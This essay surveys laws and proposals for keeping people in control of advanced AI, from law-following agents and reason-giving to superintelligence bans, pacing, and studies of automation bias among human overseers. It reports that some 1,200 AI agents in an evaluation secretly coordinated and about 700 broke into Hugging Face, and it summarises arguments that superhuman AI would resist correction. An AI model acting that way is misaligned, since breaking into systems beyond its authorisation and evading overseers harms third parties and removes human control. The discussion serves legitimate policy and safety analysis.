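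Laws that deny AI systems legal personality may leave a loophole. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could let software control a company that has no human members, so an AI system might use the company's legal personality without having its own. To keep people responsible, a legislature would therefore have to require every such company to name a human who is accountable for it.

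Giving AI agents legal duties but no rights fits human authority better than giving them full legal personality, provided that an agent's duties add to its owner's and never replace them. This arrangement might not last. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that people may be strongly tempted to give agents rights too once agents become important to the economy and society.

### Giving reasons

Obeying the law leaves an AI system with many decisions to make, and people need a way to review them. Courts face the same problem with government agencies, whose experts know far more than judges about drugs or aircraft. One solution is to make the experts give reasons. In 1983 the US Supreme Court rejected a road safety agency's decision to drop a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The judges weren't engineers, but they could see that the agency had failed to explain why it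 didn't simply require airbags.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that this could be a model for overseeing AI systems that people can't fully understand. The law already uses it for trustees, who may manage investments for a family that knows nothing about bonds. If an AI system refuses a nurse's loan application because she missed two payments, it could be required to state that reason and the rule that allowed it to consider missed payments. A loan officer could then check whether she missed them.

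This works only if the stated reason is the real one, which is not guaranteed even with people. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census. Officials said they needed the answers to enforce voting rights law, but internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before he had that reason, and the court concluded that the explanation seemed contrived. An AI model may leave no such record. It can write a plausible justification for either answer in seconds, and Kolt and colleagues warn that the available methods for reading a model's reasoning are often unreliable.

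An AI's stated reasons are easier to test than a commerce secretary's, because the bank can run the same decision again. It can delete the nurse's missed payments from her application and see whether the system still refuses her. If it does, the missed payments were probably not the whole reason. The bank could repeat this for a thousand refusals and report how often removing the stated reason changed the decision. This check works well for simple decisions, but it's much less useful when the system is designing a new drug and nobody knows which facts to change.

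### Lawful, profitable and bad for the customer

An agent can obey every law and explain itself honestly but still treat people badly. Suppose a bank has 200,000 customers who each keep £10,000 in an account that pays 1% interest. It also offers an account with the same terms that pays 4%. The bank tells its AI agent to answer customers' questions truthfully but not to mention the better account unless they ask about it.

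If the law required only that banks tell the truth, a law-following AI agent would obey a bank's instruction not to mention its 4% account to customers, even though this would cost each customer £300 a year and save the bank £60 million. If a customer asked why it hadn't mentioned the account, the agent could truthfully reply that the bank had told it not to. In Britain, the Consumer Duty might well forbid such an instruction.

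One remedy, which Kolt and colleagues discuss, is to give AI systems a fiduciary duty of loyalty, like a trustee's, which would require them to act strictly in their users' best interests. The agent would then have to mention the better account. But the bank pays for the agent and would have little reason to offer one that costs it £60 million a year, so the law would probably have to impose the duty. Alternatively, the customer could use her own agent to ask the bank about better rates, and the bank's agent would have to answer truthfully.

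Another remedy is to give the bank's agent moral values, so that it refuses to keep quiet. O'Keefe and colleagues leave room for moral reasoning as well as law in limiting AI. But the bank could fairly ask why a software developer should decide how it sells savings accounts. If the practice is wrong, it would be better for the legislature to ban it. Law-following agents would then have to stop the practice at every bank as soon as the ban took effect, which is faster than retraining thousands of employees.

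That remedy depends on people keeping control of the law. Kolt points out that AI systems can already draft legislation and interpret contracts, and expects them to take a growing part in making and enforcing law. If legislators pass AI-written rules they haven't understood, law-following agents will obey those rules too.

### People set the goals, agents choose the means

The law mostly restricts what an agent may do, so someone still has to decide what it should work towards. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that people set collective priorities and acceptable risks, while agents decide how to pursue those priorities. He applies this to science, where grant committees now usually choose the problem, the method and the researchers together. In his scheme, a human-governed body would choose the problem and reward independently checked progress, and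 AI agents would develop and test their own hypotheses.

For example, a health fund might offer £50 million for research that prevents strokes and forbid any trial on patients without approval from an ethics committee. The public can sensibly judge whether preventing strokes is worth the money, even if few people could judge the chemistry. The division is attractive because it keeps people in charge of the questions they are best placed to answer.

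The weak point is the measure of success. Strokes take years to count, so the fund might reward lower blood pressure instead, and the agents might find a drug that lowers blood pressure but prevents few strokes. Törnberg recognises this danger and wants people to be able to revise the goals and leave room for open-ended research. His proposal is still largely untested. He suggests giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results, and he runs an experimental journal for AI researchers that applies some of his principles.

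Choosing the means can also be more dangerous than choosing the goal. Törnberg begins with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 of them were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work. About 700 took part in the break-in to try to learn more about the evaluation system. People had set the task, but the agents chose a means that nobody at OpenAI had authorised.

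Punishing those agents would have achieved little, because a developer can copy or replace an agent at will. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to be accountable for the agents they operate, with records of what each agent did. He also wants people to set limits on what agents may do. The law already sets many such limits, including a ban on breaking into other companies' computers. But O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents won't obey the law by default, and that making advanced agents do so reliably may be difficult.

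## Two rejections of the middle course: do not build, or add no new law

Approval triggers, accountable managers and law-following agents all belong to a middle course, in which companies continue building more capable AI and new rules keep people in charge of it. Some critics reject this course because they believe nobody knows how to control AI that exceeds people in nearly every field, so nobody should build it yet. Others reject it because they regard AI as an ordinary technology that engineers, competitors and courts can control without laws written specifically for it.

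### The case for not building

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, make the starkest case against building superhuman AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They start by noting that developers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers are good, rather than designing it part by part as engineers design a bridge. Nobody can yet read those numbers reliably enough to see what the system is trying to achieve, so its aims may differ from the ones its developer wanted. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but provide almost no energy.

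They also argue that a system far more capable than people would pursue its own aims and defeat anyone who tried to correct it. If people lost control of it, they could not regain it and learn from the mistake, so methods of control tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time.

The point about a single attempt is hard to dismiss, and it holds even if disaster is unlikely. The book's title claims much more. If developers can't specify a system's aims precisely, the aims may be wrong, but they won't necessarily be lethal.

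A much broader group supports a ban without accepting the whole argument. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban: a broad consensus among scientists that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong support from the public.

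The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them. The statement gathered more than 70,000 signatures before the end of 2025. In the organisers' own poll, 64% of respondents agreed and 5% supported the status quo, as *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports. Most respondents had probably thought little about what a ban would involve, so the poll is better evidence of unease than of support for a particular law.

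The statement would not restrict most AI. A savings agent, a chess program or a program that finds tumours in X-rays could keep improving, because each exceeds people in at most one field.

Its first condition would be hard to apply. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe but the other 20% included most of the leading safety researchers, it is unclear whether that would count as a consensus, or who would decide. The statement is a few lines long, and its signatories didn't try to draft a law.

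Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). The bill is stricter than the statement, which would allow superintelligence once both conditions were met.

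A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check, and they cannot tell from a half-trained model whether it will outperform everyone at everything, so Yudkowsky and Soares would control chips instead. Under an international treaty, anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 would have to let inspectors monitor the chips. Governments would also stop researchers from publishing more efficient training methods, and would be ready to destroy secret data centres by force. Counting chips is sensible because few factories can make the best ones. But such a low limit would subject a great deal of harmless research to monitoring, and the limit on publication would stop scientists from sharing work that has many other uses.

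MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a first step that should appeal to people who doubt the need for a ban. Countries would build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, and could decide later whether to use it. A government that didn't start building one until it wanted a halt might need years to locate the chips.

### The price of waiting

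Delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

Suppose that waiting ten years to build superintelligence would mean 100 million deaths, 10 million a year, from diseases it would have cured. If building it now carried a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths would be 400 million, so waiting would be better. At a 1% chance, they would be 80 million, so building would be better. The break-even chance is 1.25%. If ten years of safety research would only halve the danger rather than eliminate it, the break-even chance would be 2.5%.

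Nobody can estimate the real chance of catastrophe this precisely, so the calculation can't settle the dispute. It shows that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may still reasonably favour a ban, and that the case for a ban depends on whether researchers would use the time it gained well. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting their loss would make waiting more attractive.

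Many people would also object to a few companies taking even a 1% risk with everyone's lives. The statement's second condition addresses that objection because under it the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. People might refuse because they didn't want to lose their jobs or their say in how society works.

### Slowing down without stopping

Several proposals from inside the industry sound like a ban but would let development continue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed, either in a given country or worldwide. Under this definition, a company could still build the most capable systems at a later date.

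In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). On 28 July employees of competing AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Their request is close to MIRI's off switch, although most signatories would presumably use such a switch much less readily than MIRI would.

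Amodei went further in September, when he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He said this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that they can learn a great deal from current models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

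Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He instead proposes a law, which Mynavi News describes in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government testers or approved auditors would examine the model with access close to that of employees. Officials could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable or the safeguards were too weak for its capability.

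The law would also require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each model.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When work could go ahead |
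|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence Statement | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence for good, other advanced AI for a time | Never for superintelligence, and after federal regulation for the rest |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Now, while governments develop the means to slow it |
| Amodei's proposed law | Unsafe models, and the immediate use of new ones to build the next | After 60 to 90 days, if officials don't object |

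The proposals differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. Under Amodei's speed limit, the company goes ahead when the time runs out, so officials are humans on the loop. Under the Superintelligence Statement, work on superintelligence stays stopped until people approve it, which puts them in the loop.

The speed limit would matter more as AI research got faster. If each model must help build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year even if AI does all the work instantly, and a 60-day wait allows about six. Anthropic is now trying a 14-day wait on its own models, which would allow 26. But no waiting period limits how much each generation can improve. Andrew Yoon, of the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration, according to Common Dreams.

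Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the testing. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so officials might give dangerous companies a "stamp of approval". If they are right, the power to block unsafe models is of little use, because officials won't know which ones to block. A ban on whole classes of model avoids this problem but also stops some safe models.

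Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but doubts Anthropic's intentions. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law. Anthropic could resolve this doubt by backing a bill that matches the essay.

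### Alexandr Wang and the "handover"

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, comes closest among industry leaders to the premise of a ban. He posted a statement on X on 22 November 2026, two days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang as writing, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He also wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

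Someone who believes this has a strong reason not to build such a system. But Wang only called for the industry to leave its "default path", and did not ask for a ban or a law. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

Wang's post the next day, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, was slightly more specific. He said the path was not inevitable and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every lab to spend the vast majority of its computing power on customers rather than recursive self-improvement. Labs could still use the remaining minority of a very large total for self-improvement. His statement is useful evidence of what a leading developer fears, but it commits Meta to nothing that an outsider could check.

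### The case for adding no new law

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that a handover is approaching. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Similarly, a hospital can't use an excellent diagnostic model until someone has connected it to patients' records, tested it, trained the doctors and settled who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such changes to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

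They also think that people can control a system without perfecting its values. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor it, audit it and build in fail-safes, as engineers already do with dangerous machinery. Preventing misuse also requires defences outside the model. A model that writes a polite email about an unpaid invoice can't distinguish an accountant from a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers.

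Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over restrictions on who may build powerful AI. They argue that restrictions would leave the technology with a few companies, and that a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not oppose all new rules, and they want governments to gather better evidence about how people use AI and how it fails. In November 2025 they published an article on their common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Both sides agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial, and that AGI in a strong sense would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their view of "AI as normal technology" is therefore partly a forecast, and someone who accepts its reasoning should change their mind about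 policy if the forecast fails.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence. Wang says that AI still lacks know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, which are much the same obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Wang expects these obstacles to fall quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to fall slowly. An AI's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't settle the disagreement, because mathematicians can use a proof without the kind of reorganisation that a hospital would need to use AI.

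Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is harder to apply to AI research, because an AI company can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. The break-in at Hugging Face also came from agents inside a developer's test, before anybody had adopted them. Defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology can reply that this was a familiar kind of security failure and that tighter permissions would have prevented it, but slow adoption by everyone else would not have helped.

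Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, puts more trust in engineering. In June 2025 he told a technology conference in Paris that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open. On Joe Rogan's podcast that December, he argued that much of AI's growing power goes into making it more reliable, since a model with more computing power can work step by step and check facts before it answers. Nvidia earns more when developers use more computing power, but the argument holds for many ordinary errors. It is weaker for a system that uses the same power to pursue a mistaken goal.

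Aviation, the usual example of safety through engineering, doesn't support relying on engineering without law. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft while Boeing still had confidence in it, and Boeing's engineers later corrected the fault.

### Courts, customers and the White House accord

People who oppose new AI laws usually accept that companies should pay for the harm they cause. Existing law lets victims sue a careless developer, and the risk of a large claim gives developers a reason to be careful. Courts can also order a defendant to stop doing something. Campaigners have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing AI, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), so courts may hear even the case for a halt under existing law.

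Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $200 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for society but not for the company. Amodei wants to keep liability but denies that it is enough alone, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

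Existing law can also give officials surprising power to intervene without a new AI law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But the department cited undefined national security concerns, so neither Anthropic nor the public could easily tell what would make the models acceptable. A new law with stated tests would restrain officials as well as companies.

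Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a criticism of Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could block it. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out smaller rivals. His complaint about officials is a good reason to allow appeals to a court. His concern about smaller rivals has less force against a law that applies only to companies at or near the frontier.

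The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

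These are sensible controls, of a kind familiar to bank supervisors. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore choose an auditor that suits it. The companies promise to correct any dangerous fault an auditor finds, but no official could use the accord to make them do so.

Its title may also cause confusion. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If the definition covers ordinary AI, agencies will use the term even for spam filters, while the people who want to ban superintelligence mean a system that nobody has yet built.

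### What officials can order under the new laws

Some governments have already rejected the view that existing law is enough. The European Commission has the strongest new powers, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under these rules, developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

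The Commission can demand documents and test a model, or appoint experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is up to €1.5 billion.

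This is a credible point of intervention in Bailey's sense, but it comes late for anyone who thinks training itself is dangerous. The Commission, like a British regulator, can't stop an American company from using the model in the United States to build the next one.

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version of the act would have prohibited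 the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that clause.

Officials in California and New York can therefore punish a company for hiding an incident, but neither law lets them hold back a model because it is dangerous. A $3 million fine is trivial to a company worth a trillion dollars, although a public accusation by an attorney general might matter to it. Illinois has adopted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, and the growing number of state laws is one reason companies want a single federal one.

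### When developers stopped themselves

In 2026 the most important decisions to hold back AI came from the companies building it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in in July had forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Meta delayed its Muse model for months.

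Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It is continuing small-scale research in the meantime. Mynavi News reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others.

Supporters of self-regulation can fairly say that none of this needed a new law. Developers have good reasons to avoid a disaster, including their reputation, their customers and the threat of lawsuits. Anthropic's delay is their best evidence, because Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. The accord could make such restraint more regular. On 22 November, OpenAI asked its rivals to agree on shared safety standards, according to *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii* (Sfrijan, 2026).

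People who want a ban see the same events as a warning. OpenAI's July pause came after its agents attacked another company. The pauses were short, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models, as Actualno notes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the month it had been due to start training that model's successor. A six-week pause does not show that a company would accept the ten years a ban might require.

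The pauses show that a company can delay a training run for weeks and survive, which refutes the strongest version of the claim that nobody can slow AI down. They are weaker evidence that companies can be trusted to pause, because outsiders seldom hear about the pauses that companies considered and rejected. Anthropic also announced its delay in the month it first sold shares to the public, when it had a particular interest in appearing careful.

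Evaluators inside the companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit them, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. In a letter dated 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories asked frontier labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. They added that they did not see the agreement as a replacement for government action.

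In January Anthropic will decide whether its safeguards have improved enough for training to begin, and it says it will wait longer if they haven't. If it goes ahead too soon, neither California's law nor New York's will let an official stop it.

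## Can people judge work beyond their own ability?

A patient who could never perform heart surgery can still choose a surgeon sensibly. She can look up how many of his patients survived, ask another surgeon whether she needs the operation, and notice afterwards whether she feels better. People often supervise experts this way, so overseers may still be able to judge an AI system that is better than they are at some task. But a bank's approval rule, or a government's power to block a dangerous model, achieves little if the people using it can't tell good work from bad.

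Experiments give some reason for pessimism, because people often miss a machine's mistakes even on work they can do themselves.

### Following a machine that is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that the ratings suggested to them came from a new AI product, but the experimenters were simulating it. The experimenters made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

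When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the very experienced. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap probably exaggerates the harm a little, since the correct suggestions may have raised the 80% figure. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

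Teaching people about AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

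The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is averaged over all six cases, but the flawed advice contained planted errors in only three. If those errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared.

Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than people working without help. Laziness seems to be part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as AI-generated.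 They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already liked AI.

These results may make professionals look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Three other studies that tested experts on such tasks found some bias, but much weaker evidence of it.

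A trial with real patients was also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with the notes of doctors whose patients had not. The two sets of notes were hard to tell apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison didn't measure whether doctors would fall for bad advice, which they might do even if they don't copy good advice.

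Better design can reduce the bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light ratings came from three other AI models, so the doctors were still relying on AI to catch errors, which works as long as the models make different mistakes.

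### Rules that assume a good reviewer

Legislators often write human oversight into law without checking whether people can do it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official keep discretion over the result, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask.

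Green's examples show officials trusting software both too much and too little. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. When software that predicts reoffending advised American judges to release defendants, the judges often overruled it. They were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Telling officials to be careful may not help much. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's work. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which expects overseers to remain aware of the bias.

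Green's larger complaint is that a useless reviewer does harm. A welfare agency can buy a faulty algorithm, promise that a caseworker will check it, and blame the caseworker when the algorithm cuts off someone's benefits. Before the agency uses the algorithm, he wants it to justify that choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval. If the algorithm is too unreliable to use without constant correction, the agency should improve it or drop it.

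Putting the burden of proof on the agency is sensible, and a financial supervisor could ask the same of a bank. But Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. He mentions a study of a Pennsylvania child welfare office where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies to a loan officer who confirms each refusal but not to a manager who limits in advance how many bonds an agent may sell.

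### When people improve on the machine

A reviewer can miss many errors and still be useful, so it helps to compare people and AI working together with each working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

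People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it. But on average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23.

Which party was stronger made a great difference. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks, with AI that was 73% accurate on both of the following:

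| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species of sparrow, but a person who is little better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell when the AI is wrong, and so overrules it at the wrong times.

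Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's chatbots, but the losses have so far persisted with generative AI. There was some reason to hope they were fading, because the analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure depends on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it isn't evidence that the losses have grown.

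The new analysis is an example of the problem. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check and admit that larger independent audits are needed.

Doctors can fail to benefit from an AI that diagnoses better than they do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnoses, though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement and other work that suggests larger benefits when doctors have training in AI or a workflow built around collaboration.

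Dividing the work also seems to help, since results in the 2026 analysis were better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task. This fits the finding about birds and hotel reviews, because each can do what it does best. However, the comparison was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

These studies weaken the claim that a human check makes AI more accurate. They are less useful for deciding whether to keep the check, because a typical accuracy score counts every error equally. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer stops 3 of the bad ones and mistakenly delays 15 good ones. The system is now less accurate, with 22 errors instead of 10. But if each bad payment loses £5,000 and each delay costs £20, she has saved £15,000 at a cost of £300. A veto is worth having when using it wrongly does little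 harm, but it is much harder to defend when it could delay urgent medical treatment.

### When checking is easier than doing

Some work is far easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051. The person checking doesn't need to be as clever as whoever found the answer, or to know how they found it.

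Formal proofs are an extreme case. A computer checks proofs written in Lean, so a mathematician can trust one from an AI system even if she could never have written it and can't follow it. She still has to make sure that the system proved the right statement. Suppose a bank asks for a proof that its software never pays the same invoice twice. If the formal statement identifies invoices by their number, the proof may be valid, but the software will still pay twice if a supplier sends the same bill under two numbers.

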